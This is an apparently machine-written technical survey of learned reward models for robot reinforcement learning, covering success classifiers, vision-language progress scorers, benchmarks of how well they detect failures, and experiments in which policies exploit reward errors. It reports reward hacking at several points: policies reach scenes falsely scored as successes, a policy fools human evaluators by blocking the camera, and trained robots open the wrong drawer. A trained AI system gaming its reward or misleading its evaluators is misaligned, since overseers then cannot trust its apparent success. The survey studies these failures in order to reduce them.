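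The reward is closely related to potential-based shaping. With V = −d as the potential of each scene o,

r = [γV(o′) − V(o)] + (1 − γ)V(o′)

The part in brackets is pure shaping, which cannot change which policy is best. The remaining part gives a higher reward in scenes from which the demonstrators would soon have finished. With the γ of 0.9 that Ghasemipour and colleagues used, it subtracts a tenth of the predicted remaining steps from the reward at every step. If the model wrongly predicts that a scene is close to the goal, this part steers the robot towards that scene, and if the predicted number of steps is low enough, the attempt ends and is wrongly counted as a success.

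About 20 hours of practice on real robots raised their success at pushing blocks around a table from 62–63% to 87–88%, while increasing the number of episodes for that kind of task by only about 3%. One person supervised three or four robots, stepping in only to reset a table when a block had fallen off or nobody had shuffled the blocks for five minutes. The same method taught two robots to push a plastic banana, which did not appear in the robot data. Success rose from 63% to 85% in about eight hours, as the policy learned to push the banana at its middle or tips so that it wouldn't spin.

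The method has trouble when the camera images don't reveal whether the robot has succeeded. In a simulated task, a robot had to push a peg all the way into a socket, but no camera showed whether the peg was fully in. Ghasemipour and colleagues added a bonus for true success, which the simulator could detect. A physical robot would need another sensor or a person to detect it.

Ghasemipour and colleagues also found that success could fall if training continued after success had peaked. They describe this as over-optimisation of the learned reward and say its causes need further study. Gao and colleagues measured a similar pattern in language models, but Ghasemipour and colleagues give no comparable curve for robots.

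### A key press for success, and the results of 2026

In seven of RL-100's eight real tasks, a human supervisor presses a key when the robot succeeds, which gives it a reward of 1 and ends the attempt. Small penalties for each time step and for jerky movement encourage it to work quickly and smoothly. For the eighth task, pushing a T-shaped block into position, Lei and colleagues wrote a dense reward. If e is the error in the block's position and angle, the robot receives exp(−3e) − 1 at each step, and loses a further point whenever the block barely moves.

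Lei and colleagues start training with imitation, continue with several rounds of reinforcement learning on recorded attempts, and end with a short period of live practice. The better of two imitation methods succeeded 67.8% of the time on average, and reinforcement learning on recorded attempts raised this to 91.8%. The final policies succeeded in all 1,000 test episodes, and a juicing robot served customers in a shopping mall for about seven hours without a failure. Success fell to about 90% when the researchers changed the surroundings or the physics without retraining.

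In 2026, researchers tried to reduce the amount of labelling and practice needed. In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model to score progress from camera images. On two types of real robot, they weighted behaviour cloning by these scores, which improved on ordinary fine-tuning in all four tasks. They trained policies to maximise the scores only in simulation, so no policy could learn on the physical robots to exploit situations that the model scored too highly.

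Tang, Chen and colleagues trained a small policy to steer a large one, which they left unchanged (*Improving Robotic Generalist Policies via Flow Reversal Steering*, 2026). Like Diffusion Policy, many vision-language-action models generate movements from random noise, so the choice of noise determines the movement. A person or a vision-language model suggests a rough direction, and running the large policy backwards finds noise that produces a similar but more skilful movement. Training the small policy to copy the noise choices from ten recorded attempts took about a minute and raised success by up to 95 percentage points. With reinforcement learning, one successful steered attempt was enough to start improving on tasks that the large policy almost always failed. The method works with any reward, so it does not specify who or what judges success.

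### How easily can a policy exploit these rewards?

The four main systems differ both in who or what decides success and in how hard the policy optimises against the decision.

| System | Who or what decides success | What the policy learns to do | Human work during practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | Image classifier, trained in advance | Maximise the reward, preferably soon | Watching and correcting |
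| RECAP | A person, once per attempt | Imitate actions labelled better than expected | Labels, resets and optional corrections |
| Ghasemipour and colleagues | Frozen model that predicts the remaining steps | Maximise predicted progress | Occasional resets for three or four robots |
| RL-100 | A person with a key, or a formula for one task | Maximise the reward in limited updates | Watching every attempt and pressing the key |

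Human labelling takes a lot of work, as box assembly with RECAP took 1,920 attempts and a person had to judge each one. Human labels may also be hard to exploit, but this is less certain. A policy that gets a few hundred verdicts between updates has few chances to learn what misleads the person, and someone beside the robot can look at the scene from several sides. However, none of these teams reported how often their labels were wrong or tested whether a policy had learned to mislead the labellers, and in OpenAI's experiment a policy fooled human evaluators by putting the robot hand in front of the camera.

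Ghasemipour and colleagues showed that an automatic success detector lets one person train several robots. The drop in success after too much training suggests that the policies exploited errors in the reward. However, the researchers did not compare the detector's labels with a person's as training went on, which would have shown whether false successes became more common.

Liang and colleagues argue that a reward model used to choose between recorded attempts only has to rank them correctly, but that it must be more accurate the harder a policy optimises against it.

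RECAP's label should limit this pressure, and Bayes' rule shows by how much. If the policy learns the probabilities in its data exactly, asking for a positive label changes the probability of action a to

π(a | positive) = π(a) × P(positive | a) / P(positive)

Because P(positive | a) can't exceed 1, one round of training can make an action at most 1/0.4 = 2.5 times as likely in a situation where 40% of the recorded actions are positive. When 10% are positive, the limit is 10 times. A common alternative multiplies an action's probability by exp(A/β) before rescaling, where A is the action's advantage and β is a constant. If an error in the value function inflates the advantage from β to 5β, the multiplier rises from 2.7 to about 148. With RECAP, the same error has no effect if the action was already above the cutoff.

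The limit applies to each round, so an error that persists can still grow. Amin and colleagues slow this growth by keeping the old data and restarting each round from the original pretrained model. They can also strengthen the label's effect when the robot acts, but found that strengthening it too much can make the motions overly aggressive.

On the same T-shirt data, RECAP had far higher throughput than two other ways of using the value function. One was PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, and the other was advantage-weighted regression, which imitates actions with a higher advantage more strongly. The comparison did not test whether the label also makes a policy less likely to exploit a flawed reward. That would require training with each method on the same flawed reward and counting how many of the rewarded attempts a person rejected.

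## General-purpose reward models built on vision-language models, 2022 to 2026

HIL-SERL, RECAP and RL-100 all need a new classifier or a person to judge success for each new task. A policy that follows hundreds of instructions would need hundreds of classifiers or a lot of human time. Researchers have therefore tried to build a single evaluator that works across tasks, taking camera images and an instruction and returning a score. Vision-language models are a natural starting point because they have learned from images and text what an open drawer or a folded towel looks like.

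### From matching captions to training on robots

The earliest attempts, from 2022 onwards, used CLIP, a model that turns images and sentences into lists of numbers and gives an image and its caption similar lists. If u is the list for the camera image and v the list for a description of the finished task, the reward can be the cosine of the angle between them:

r = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

A vision-language model can provide a reward by encoding two inputs as lists of numbers, or vectors, and measuring their similarity. The reward is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have nothing in common. VLM-RM (2024) scores how well an image matches a task description, and RoboCLIP (2023) scores how closely an attempt resembles a demonstration. Neither method requires anyone to label data, but the score depends on how the whole scene looks. Liang and colleagues explain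 in their survey of robotic reward models that a global similarity score can average away the small changes that matter. The score can also drop when a robot backs away from an object to get a better grip, even though the task is going well.

RL-VLM-F (2024) has a vision-language model choose which of two images better satisfies the task, then fits a reward to the choices, usually with the Bradley–Terry model. This saves people time, but every task still needs its own reward model, which inherits the vision-language model's errors.

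Since 2025, several teams have trained vision-language models on recordings of many robots doing many tasks. Three of the best documented are RoboReward, by Lee and colleagues, the model that Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Dopamine*, trained to judge changes between two moments, and the one that Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, trained partly on failed attempts. (The Robometer team is not the one that wrote the survey.)

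### Is it done, how far along is it, which is better?

The output of all these models is called a reward, but it means different things in different models. The survey sorts the 114 methods it covers into five families by what their output means.

| Question | Family | Typical output | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the task done, or will it fail? | Outcome | Success probability or final grade | RoboCLIP, RoboReward |
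| How far along is it? | Absolute progress | Percentage of the task completed | VLM-RM |
| Which is better? | Relative | Preference, or signed change between two states | RL-VLM-F, Robo-Dopamine |
| Which stage is it at, how long is left, or what return can the robot expect? | Temporal value | Position within a stage, time left or expected return | The value function in RECAP |
| Several of these | Hybrid | Separate scores | Robometer, Large Reward Models |

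Progress, expected return and preferences reflect mistakes differently. If a robot has put one of two blocks in a box and then knocks the box over, its progress should fall from 50% to zero. Its expected return may hardly change if the policy nearly always recovers from this mistake, so an engineer who treats expected return as a measure of progress would conclude that knocking over the box did little harm. A preference would only rank the attempt below some other attempt, which may itself be poor.

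### RoboReward: a grade at the end

Lee and colleagues wanted a model that grades whole attempts. They first compared three kinds of learned reward on simulated manipulation tasks: success or failure, continuous progress, and progress in five steps. Policies learned faster from either progress reward than from the success label. The team chose the five steps because people can assign them more consistently than a continuous score:

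- 1: no change relevant to the goal
- 2: a small but insufficient change
- 3: good progress, but major or multiple requirements are unmet
- 4: one minor requirement is unmet
- 5: everything is satisfied

The main difficulty was finding failures. Open X-Embodiment, which supplied most of the variety, consists of successful demonstrations, so every one would get a 5. Lee and colleagues constructed failures from these successes by changing the instruction paired with a video. A recording of a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a partial success at putting the pepper on a shelf and a complete failure at cleaning the pot. They also cut videos short while keeping the original instruction. A vision-language model generated the new instructions and filtered out examples whose grade didn't fit the rubric. Natural failures came from RoboArena, a collection of real policy evaluations with progress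 scores from human judges. The training set had 45,072 graded examples.

People checked all 2,831 test examples in the benchmark. Lee and colleagues compared 22 models by mean absolute error, the average distance between the predicted grade and the correct one. A model that always answers 3 is never off by more than 2 grades. The table shows some of the results. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

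| Model | Error averaged over all data sources | Error on RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, from which RoboReward 8B was trained | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |

Error varied widely between data sources, which the averages don't show. GPT-5's error was 0.28 on one set of recordings and 1.37 on another. RoboReward 8B, the best model overall, had an error of 1.39 on videos of a two-armed robot.

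Training without the constructed failures raised the smaller RoboReward model's error from 0.845 to 1.450, but this is weaker support for constructing failures than it appears, because most of the test examples came from the same procedure as the training examples. On RoboArena, where the failures are natural, the error was about the same with the constructed failures (0.806) as without them (0.797). Constructed failures clearly teach a model to compare a video with its instruction, but there is less evidence that they teach it what failing robots look like.

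### Labels taken from the clock

A grade arrives only at the end. A progress score at every moment would tell the robot more, but labelling a million videos frame by frame would take far too long. Many progress models therefore take their labels from elapsed time. If a successful demonstration has T frames, frame t gets the label

p(t) = t/T

Wu and colleagues used labels of this kind for their Large Reward Models. They took 11 frames from each recording, at 10% intervals from start to end, and treated each frame as further along than the one before.

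These labels rest on the assumption that a successful robot is always getting closer to its goal. If the demonstrator pauses for a second in a ten-second recording, the label rises by 0.1 although nothing has changed. If the task is finished two seconds before the recording ends, the label at that moment is only 0.8. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues checked ten recordings from each of their data sources to correct for late endings.

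A more serious problem is that a model can learn the wrong cue even when every demonstration is perfect. In recordings of a robot wiping a table, the stain shrinks as the arm moves across the table and time passes. A model can predict the labels equally well from the stain, the arm or an estimate of elapsed time, so training does not favour the stain. If another robot makes the same movement with an empty gripper, a model that relies on the arm will output 90% progress after nine seconds with the stain still there. This is the causal confusion that Tien and colleagues found in learned rewards, except that here the labelling rule itself creates it.

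Failed attempts would help a reward model distinguish progress from elapsed time, because in them time passes without success. But labeling each frame with t/T, its time divided by the attempt's length, would mark the last frame of a failure as complete, so developers who use only these labels have to leave failures out.

Some methods try to keep the model from judging progress by when a frame appears in the video. GVL shuffles the frames before asking a vision-language model how complete the task is in each. ReWiND marks only the first frame's position in its network's input, and adds reversed videos with decreasing progress labels. Liang and colleagues point out in the survey, however, that a robot dropping a cup doesn't look like a successful grasp played in reverse.

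### Robometer: adding comparisons

Robometer keeps the elapsed-time labels for successful demonstrations but adds a way to learn from failures. It adds three small output networks, or heads, to Qwen3-VL 4B. The progress head estimates the elapsed-time label, t/T, for each frame. The success head learns to output 1 for the last frame of a demonstration and 0 for the others. The preference head takes two videos and an instruction and predicts which video better satisfies the instruction.

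Comparisons help because they need no progress label for a failed attempt, only the knowledge that a success is better. Training uses three sources of pairs:

- two attempts at the same task with different outcomes
- two videos of different tasks, with the instruction for one of them, so that the other should lose and earn zero progress throughout
- a demonstration and a version of it in which part of the video runs backwards

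Both videos in a pair always have eight frames, so the model can't simply prefer the longer one.

The training dataset, RBM-1M, contains over a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot, along with videos of people. For testing, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues recorded 976 new attempts at three institutions, using six embodiments, one of which was the human hand. Three of the six also appear in RBM-1M, but none of the compared models had been trained on the new recordings.

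They used two common metrics. Value-order correlation (VOC) is the correlation between a model's score and the time at which each frame was recorded, normally computed on successful attempts. It is 1 when the score rises in a straight line with time. Kendall's τ compares the final scores of different attempts at one task. For every pair of attempts, it checks whether the model ranks them correctly, then computes

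τ = (correct pairs − wrong pairs) / all pairs

One failed, one partial and one successful attempt form three pairs. A model that ranks two pairs correctly and one wrongly scores (2 − 1)/3 ≈ 0.33.

The table shows how each addition to the training changed Robometer's results on the new recordings. The last column is the average difference between the final scores of successful and failed attempts, on a scale from 0 to 1.

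| Training | VOC | Kendall's τ | Gap between success and failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| With comparisons, but no failed attempts | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| With comparisons and failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

VOC hardly changes, while Kendall's τ doubles and the gap between success and failure quadruples. A model trained only on elapsed time scores very well on VOC even though it barely distinguishes success from failure. RoboReward's two models scored 0.50 and 0.47 on Kendall's τ. Robometer scored 0.55 when Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues trained it on RoboReward's data, so most of Robometer's lead over those models comes from its own larger dataset.

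### Robo-Dopamine: judging a change

Tan and colleagues train their model to judge how much closer to the goal a robot has come between two moments. The model receives the task description and images of four states: the start, the goal, and the states before and after the change. It returns a signed number between −1 and 1 called a hop. If Φ is progress on a scale from 0 to 1, the hop is

H = (Φ(after) − Φ(before)) / (1 − Φ(before)) when progress rises

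H = (Φ(after) − Φ(before)) / Φ(before) when progress falls

If progress rises from 0.6 to 0.8, the robot has covered half of the remaining progress, so the hop is 0.5. If it falls from 0.6 to 0.3, the robot has lost half of the progress it had made, so the hop is −0.5. Chaining hops always keeps total progress between 0 and 1, while adding up ordinary differences could take it outside that range as errors accumulate.

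The labels depend less on elapsed time than Robometer's do. People mark where each step of a demonstration begins and ends, and each step gets an equal share of the progress. If reaching for a plug takes ten seconds and inserting it takes two, a label of t/T (elapsed time over total time) would give the insertion a sixth of the progress, but these labels give it half. Within a step, progress still rises with time. The dataset has over 3,400 hours of video from real robots, simulations and people, which yields 35 million training samples.

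During use, the model averages three estimates of progress, one from chaining hops, one from comparing the current scene with the start and one from comparing it with the goal. It can also combine views from several cameras. On 180 real attempts, split equally among successes, partial successes and failures, the larger version classified 92.8% of the outcomes correctly with several cameras and 83.9% with one. GPT-5 also scored 83.9%. The single-camera version has trouble when, for example, the robot's hand covers the block it is stacking.

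### Why an accurate progress score can still mislead

Tan and colleagues also explain why progress is risky to use as a reward. The obvious choice is to pay the robot for each increase, much as Ghasemipour and colleagues paid it for each drop in the predicted steps to the goal:

r = Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

As with their reward, the part that isn't pure shaping is (1 − γ)Φ(s′), where γ is the discount factor. This part is larger in scenes with high progress. The robot therefore gets the most reward by reaching such scenes early and staying in them, and it gets no separate reward for finishing the task.

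Suppose a robot is holding a peg just above its socket, at a progress score of 0.9, and its reward is the change in that score. An attempt to insert the peg succeeds 80% of the time and raises the score by 0.1. In the other 20% of cases, the peg falls out of reach, the score drops to 0.3 and the robot can't try again. The expected reward for trying is 0.8 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.6 = −0.04, while waiting gives zero. The robot therefore maximizes its expected reward by holding the peg above the socket forever, even though every progress score is correct.

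The remedy is the potential-based shaping of Ng, Harada and Russell, with progress as the potential:

r = r_success + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here r_success is 1 on completion and 0 otherwise. The shaping terms now add up to −Φ(s₀) whatever the robot does, which is −0.9 in the example. Waiting therefore earns −0.9 and trying earns 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1, so trying is better by 0.8, the chance of success. Tan and colleagues report that their policies succeeded 85.0% of the time on three real tasks with this reward and 41.3% without the correction, and that the uncorrected policies stopped once they reached good enough states.

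The guarantee is useful only if r_success is accurate, and r_success comes from the same model. Tan and colleagues count a task as complete when the estimated progress reaches 0.95. If the model wrongly gives a scene 0.96, the robot receives the full reward for reaching it, and the theorem ensures that shaping won't discourage it. They recognise that a policy may find unfamiliar scenes with falsely high scores. As an optional safeguard, they compare the estimate made from the start with the one made from the goal, and hold back changes in progress when the two disagree. An error that affects both estimates in the same way would pass this check.

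### Testing with real failures

Model developers rarely test whether a reward model can tell a finished task from the signs that usually accompany one. Liang and colleagues built the benchmark RRM-Bench-1K to test this. It contains 1,117 videos of learned policies attempting 52 tasks on five kinds of robot, with up to three cameras per attempt. Annotators marked when each part of a task was completed or lost, and whether each camera showed enough to judge the task. A program turned the completions and losses into a score that can fall as well as rise.

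Four groups of videos, called contrast suites, each isolate one source of error.

| Suite | Example | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Action without effect | The robot presses a switch that doesn't flip | Score it below an attempt that worked |
| Broken constraint | The robot puts a product in the wrong basket | Score it below a correct placement |
| Lost achievement | The robot knocks over a shelf it has just filled | Lower the score |
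| Missing view | The camera doesn't show where the object went | Report that the evidence is insufficient |

The survey tested 27 evaluators: 19 versions of specialised reward models (including the four described here), seven general vision-language models, and a commercial model that returns probabilities for fixed answers.

Most of the stronger models did well at choosing between attempts that had ended. In 28 tasks whose attempts differed in how much they completed, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol gave its highest final score to the most complete attempt 85% of the time, compared with 44% for a random choice. When Liang and colleagues ranked all the attempts and kept the top tenth, all of Robometer's selections were fully complete, as were 93% of RoboReward's, compared with 47% for a random selection. Researchers could already use these models to filter recordings before imitation learning.

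Weaker models often give failed attempts high scores, even at this task. In the suites for missing effects and broken constraints, 34 attempts failed outright. Robometer gave 9% of them a final score at least as high as the median for completed attempts at the same task, while VLAC-8B, another specialised model, did so for 72%.

### Lost progress goes unnoticed

Judging an attempt as it happens is much harder. Liang and colleagues took all 17,381 one-second steps in which the true score changed and tested whether each evaluator's score moved in the same direction. The true score fell in only 1,702 of these steps, most of which came at the end of a failed attempt or after the robot dropped or failed to release something.

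Two numbers describe how well an evaluator detects falls. Precision is the share of its reported falls that were real, and recall is the share of real falls that it reported. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. An evaluator that reported a fall at every step would have a recall of 1, a precision of about 0.10 and an F1 of 0.18.

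The table shows results from a single camera. The general models received either the whole video or two neighbouring images at a time. VLAC-Cut is a specialised model trained on videos of failures and recoveries. The last row is a control that uses only the time.

| Evaluator | Precision on falls | Recall of falls | F1 on falls | VOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, whole video | 0.74 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
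| Claude Opus 5.5, whole video | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.93 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, pairs of images | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.34 | – |
| VLAC-Cut | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.70 |
| Robo-Dopamine 2.0, 4B | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| Robometer | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.83 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.81 |
| Clock only | – | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

The model with the best F1, 0.37, missed three quarters of the falls. Several specialised evaluators scored lower than they would have by reporting a fall every time. RoboReward scored low partly because its five grades are too coarse to register most changes within a second. Robo-Dopamine was also at a disadvantage, because it normally receives a goal image and input from several cameras but here had one camera and a blank image in place of the goal.

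The clock gets a perfect VOC even though it detects no falls and ranks no attempts. VOC measures whether a score rises with time, and labels of t/T train a model to produce scores that do. Because training and testing both assume that progress rises with time, a model's VOC can keep improving without the model learning to recognise success. On 131 attempts that went backwards or ended incomplete, the scores of 17 of the 27 evaluators tracked elapsed time more closely than the real state of the task in most cases. Robometer's scores did so on 75% of the attempts, although it was trained on comparisons and failure data.

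General vision-language models noticed fairly often when a robot dropped an object, but after it put one in the wrong place, they reported a fall in progress hardly more often than at any other time. In one video, a robot releases a product into the wrong basket and Claude Opus 5.5's score rises to full progress. Unlike a drop, which looks like a setback in any task, a wrong placement looks like success unless the evaluator checks the instruction. Robometer was among the better models at detecting wrong placements, perhaps because its training included videos paired with the wrong instruction, but no specialised model detected more than half of them. There were only 54 wrong placements, so differences between models are uncertain.

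The results for lost achievements rest on even less data, 66 steps from seven attempts. Robometer detected 55% of these steps. In the video of the falling bookshelf, five of nine evaluators cut their scores almost to zero, while VLAC-Cut, the best specialised model at detecting falls from a single camera, ended with a higher score than before.

Using a larger model doesn't seem to help, since the larger version performed about as well as the smaller one within the same series of specialised models.

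### When the camera misses the decisive moment

Liang and colleagues isolated the effect of the view by comparing videos of the same attempt from two cameras, only one of which showed the decisive moment. They scored the evaluators by Macro-F1, the average of the F1 for rises and the F1 for falls. The view that missed the decisive moment lowered Macro-F1 for 24 of 26 evaluators. About nine steps in ten are rises, so always answering "rising" gives a Macro-F1 of 0.47. Across the whole benchmark, half of the specialised models using one camera scored below that.

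More cameras help if the model can combine them. In a test on 205 clips from three synchronised cameras, GPT-6.1 Sol judged pairs of images, and its F1 for falls rose from 0.35 to 0.51 with the additional views. This was the highest figure in the survey. Robo-Dopamine and another specialised model, SOLE-R1, did better with a poor main view and two other cameras than with a good view alone, but their answers changed when the order of the cameras changed.

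In 22 videos, the camera showed nothing of the task. Given pairs of images from these videos, six of the seven general models still labelled 55% to 99% of the steps as progress. None of the 27 evaluators marked a view as impossible to judge, partly because none had that option. The prompt for image pairs required a choice between forwards and backwards, and the specialised models always return a score. When the general models received whole videos, their scores stayed almost flat on these views, so the scores may carry some information about what is missing. Of the 114 methods in the survey, ProgressLM comes closest to a proper refusal because it can answer that a question is unanswerable. However, it does this when the video doesn't match a reference demonstration, not when the robot's arm blocks the view.

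## What robots learn when trained against a learned reward, tests from 2026

Testing a reward model on recorded attempts shows how well it judges existing behaviour, but not what a robot will learn from its scores. In 2026 several teams tested this by training policies on scores from vision-language models. Some found that more accurate rewards produced more successful robots. Another found that after training, its robot opened both the correct drawer and the wrong drawer more often.

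### More accurate rewards and more successful policies

Lee and colleagues tested whether a reward model's accuracy on recordings predicts how well a policy learns from it. They used three simulated manipulation tasks and saved copies of their reward model at different stages of training, so that some were much more accurate than others. For each copy, they measured the average error on attempts left out of its training, then trained a policy on its scores until learning levelled off. The correlation between accuracy and the policies' success was 0.83.

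A real WidowX arm then practised two tasks that were not in RoboReward 8B's training data. It started with a policy learned from demonstrations and trained for 6,000 steps per task. At the end of each attempt, it received a reward from a person, RoboReward 8B or Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. The table shows success over 20 test trials.

| Source of reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Pull out a drawer |
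|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

RoboReward also had the lower error of the two models on Lee and colleagues' benchmark, so the ranking agrees with the simulated result. But two models and two tasks are little evidence of a trend, and the difference between 50% and 75% is only five trials.

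Some of Gemini's mistakes were easy for a person to spot. It gave full marks to an attempt in which the gripper missed the handle and the drawer stayed shut, and two out of five to an attempt that opened the drawer. When Lee and colleagues asked it to describe the video of the failed attempt, it answered that the fingers closed around the handle and dragged the box. It also gave full marks to a robot that was still holding the monkey above the towel.

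Liang and colleagues report similar gains with Robometer. In their policy-learning experiments, it gave success rates 2.4 to 4.5 times those of the best competing method in each category.

### Rewording the instruction

A vision-language model with no robot training can be a much worse reward. In one simulated experiment in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-VL 8B at every step whether an arm had put a nut on a peg. The predicted reward rose during training, but the arm never completed the task. It had learned to reach scenes that the model wrongly classified as success.

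Their remedy, Demo2Reward, changes only the wording of the question:

1. A person labels each moment of a few demonstrations as finished or unfinished. Cutting the recordings off at every moment turns them into many short clips.
2. A second vision-language model looks at clips that the first one misjudged and rewrites the instruction.
3. The new wording replaces the old one if it improves the score below. After 100 rounds the wording stays fixed, and policy training begins.

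score = (share of unfinished clips rejected) + 0.01 × (share of finished clips accepted)

With the small weight, the search will allow many missed successes, which slow learning, to avoid one rewarded failure, which can teach the wrong behaviour. On the task of putting a can in a container, the original wording accepted every finished clip but also 26.1% of the unfinished ones. The tuned wording accepted 68.8% of the finished clips and none of the unfinished ones. For the nut, the tuned wording accepted only 14.9% of the finished clips, yet policies trained on it did better than those trained on the original wording.

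The search fits the wording to the demonstrations, so the resulting instruction may not describe the task. One instruction for closing a box required the robot to lift the box off the table, and another described a blue stick as red. Wordings from different searches still produced policies with similar success rates.

Gumbsch and colleagues also tested the method on a real Franka arm, which held a lid and had to put it on a pot. Over three training runs, the policy trained on the tuned reward succeeded about as often as one trained on a hand-defined success test. After about 100 attempts, its success rate was 20% higher than that of a policy trained with the original wording, which often gave false positives.

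The hand-defined test checked only whether the gripper was within 2.5 cm of a target horizontally and 3.5 cm vertically. It could not detect whether the lid covered the pot. The tuned wording was stricter because it required the lid to rest on the pot without the gripper holding it. The two tests probably agree most of the time because the arm began with the lid in its grip, but the experiment's "ground truth" was itself a proxy.

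The same team tested RoboReward, which had ranked first on its own benchmark. In their simulated tasks, training with it produced no meaningful policies, whether they used its grades directly, rescaled them or converted them to success or failure. They suspect that a model trained on videos of real robots transfers poorly to simulated images.

### More success, and more wrong drawers

The real tasks described so far gave the robot little opportunity to do the right thing to the wrong object. Lee and colleagues' drawer box had a single handle, and Gumbsch and colleagues' arm was already holding the lid. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CRITICHACK*, a preprint from October, designed tasks in which such mistakes were possible. (They are not the team that built HIL-SERL.)

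In the main experiment, a simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. Luo and colleagues counted a success if the middle drawer ended at least 54 mm open. They counted a wrong-object failure if the robot failed the task and the upper drawer opened more than 20 mm further. Both measurements came from the simulator's record of the drawer positions, which the reward models never received.

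The starting policy, trained only on demonstrations, succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Luo and colleagues then trained it by reinforcement learning for 5,040 attempts, using Robometer's estimated probability of success at the end of each attempt as the reward. For comparison, they based the reward in other runs on how far the middle drawer had actually opened. The table shows the changes in percentage points, measured over 512 test attempts per policy.

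| Reward during training | Training runs | Change in success | Change in wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| True drawer opening | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward 8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's own training recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |

Both outcomes increased in all five Robometer runs. These runs ended with a wrong-object failure rate 9.2 points higher than the runs trained on the true drawer opening (95% interval about 5 to 13). Luo and colleagues repeated the comparison on a second machine with three new runs per reward, and the difference across all eight runs per reward was 8.3 points.

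The last row uses Robometer's published recipe for reinforcement learning. It penalizes the robot for each time step, rewards predicted progress, and ends the attempt when the estimated probability of success passes 0.6. On another set of drawer attempts, that threshold classified 73% of the real successes and 89% of the wrong-object failures as successful.

The success rate rose from 17% to 27%, but that alone doesn't show that the training succeeded. Across the eight Robometer runs, about half of the additional successes came from attempts that also opened the upper drawer.

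This is not necessarily reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. If the true reward depends only on success, the trained policy gets a higher true reward than the policy it started from. It gets a lower one only if the true reward penalizes opening the wrong drawer heavily enough.

Luo and colleagues ran the policies on a real Franka arm, with 120 trials for the starting policy and for each reward. Wrong-object failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% after training on Robometer, compared with 10.0% after training on the true opening. The 14.2-point difference between the two rewards has a wide interval, from about 4 to 25 points, but it excludes zero. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and 20.0% with the true opening. All the learning happened in simulation, so the trials show that the increase in wrong-object failures carries over to hardware, but not what a policy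 would learn by practising on a physical robot.

### How an average hid the problem

Robometer usually scored successes above failures on this task, but it barely distinguished successes from wrong-object failures. AUROC, a common measure of accuracy, is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On the starting policy's attempts, Robometer's AUROC was 0.850, but it dropped to 0.539 when Luo and colleagues compared successes only with wrong-object failures.

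The overall figure is a weighted average. Of the 424 failures, 72 were wrong-object failures and 352 were other failures, in which the robot usually achieved little. Robometer separated the successes from these other failures well, with an AUROC of 0.914. The shares of the two groups are 0.17 and 0.83, so

0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 ≈ 0.85

A reward model can therefore score well overall by recognising attempts that go nowhere, even if it can barely tell one drawer from another.

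Luo and colleagues confirmed this by changing the instruction while keeping the same images. When they changed the instruction to "pick up the cup", Robometer's scores fell almost to zero, so the model responded to the type of task. When the instruction was to open the top drawer, it still gave higher scores to attempts that had opened the middle one (0.75 against 0.60 on average).

RoboReward made the same mistake, although its rubric gives the lowest grade to a robot that handles the wrong object. Its scores for the starting policy's attempts, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.95 for both successes and wrong-object failures. According to Luo and colleagues, Robometer's developers had already found that RoboReward gives high scores to such failures and that these false positives reinforce the wrong behaviour during training, but Robometer turned out to have the same weakness.

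A likely explanation is that the mismatched videos and instructions in Robometer's training data were too easy to detect. If a video comes from a task with a different action or room, the model can reject it without identifying which object the instruction refers to. Luo and colleagues recommend adding harder examples that show the same action on a different object in the same scene.

### Why both outcomes become more common

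Training can increase wrong-object failures even if the reward model ranks them below successes. The reason follows from the same training goal that direct preference optimisation starts from, which is to

maximise E_π[r(τ)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here r(τ) is the reward for attempt τ, and β again sets how strongly to discourage departures from the starting policy π₀. Now define

π*(τ) = π₀(τ) exp(r(τ)/β) / Z

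where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives r(τ) = β log(π*(τ)/π₀(τ)) + β log Z. If we substitute this into the objective, π₀ cancels and leaves

β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on π. The second is largest when the KL divergence is zero, so the best policy is π*. In short,

π*(τ) ∝ π₀(τ) exp(r(τ)/β)

Training multiplies the probability of each attempt by a factor that grows with its score, then rescales all the probabilities. The table shows this calculation for the drawer policy's real starting shares, with β = 0.5. The scores are invented for illustration, and all attempts of the same type have the same score.

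| Outcome | Starting share | Illustrative score | exp(score/0.5) | Share × factor | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.70 | 4.06 | 0.70 | 31% |
| Wrong drawer | 14.1% | 0.65 | 3.67 | 0.52 | 23% |
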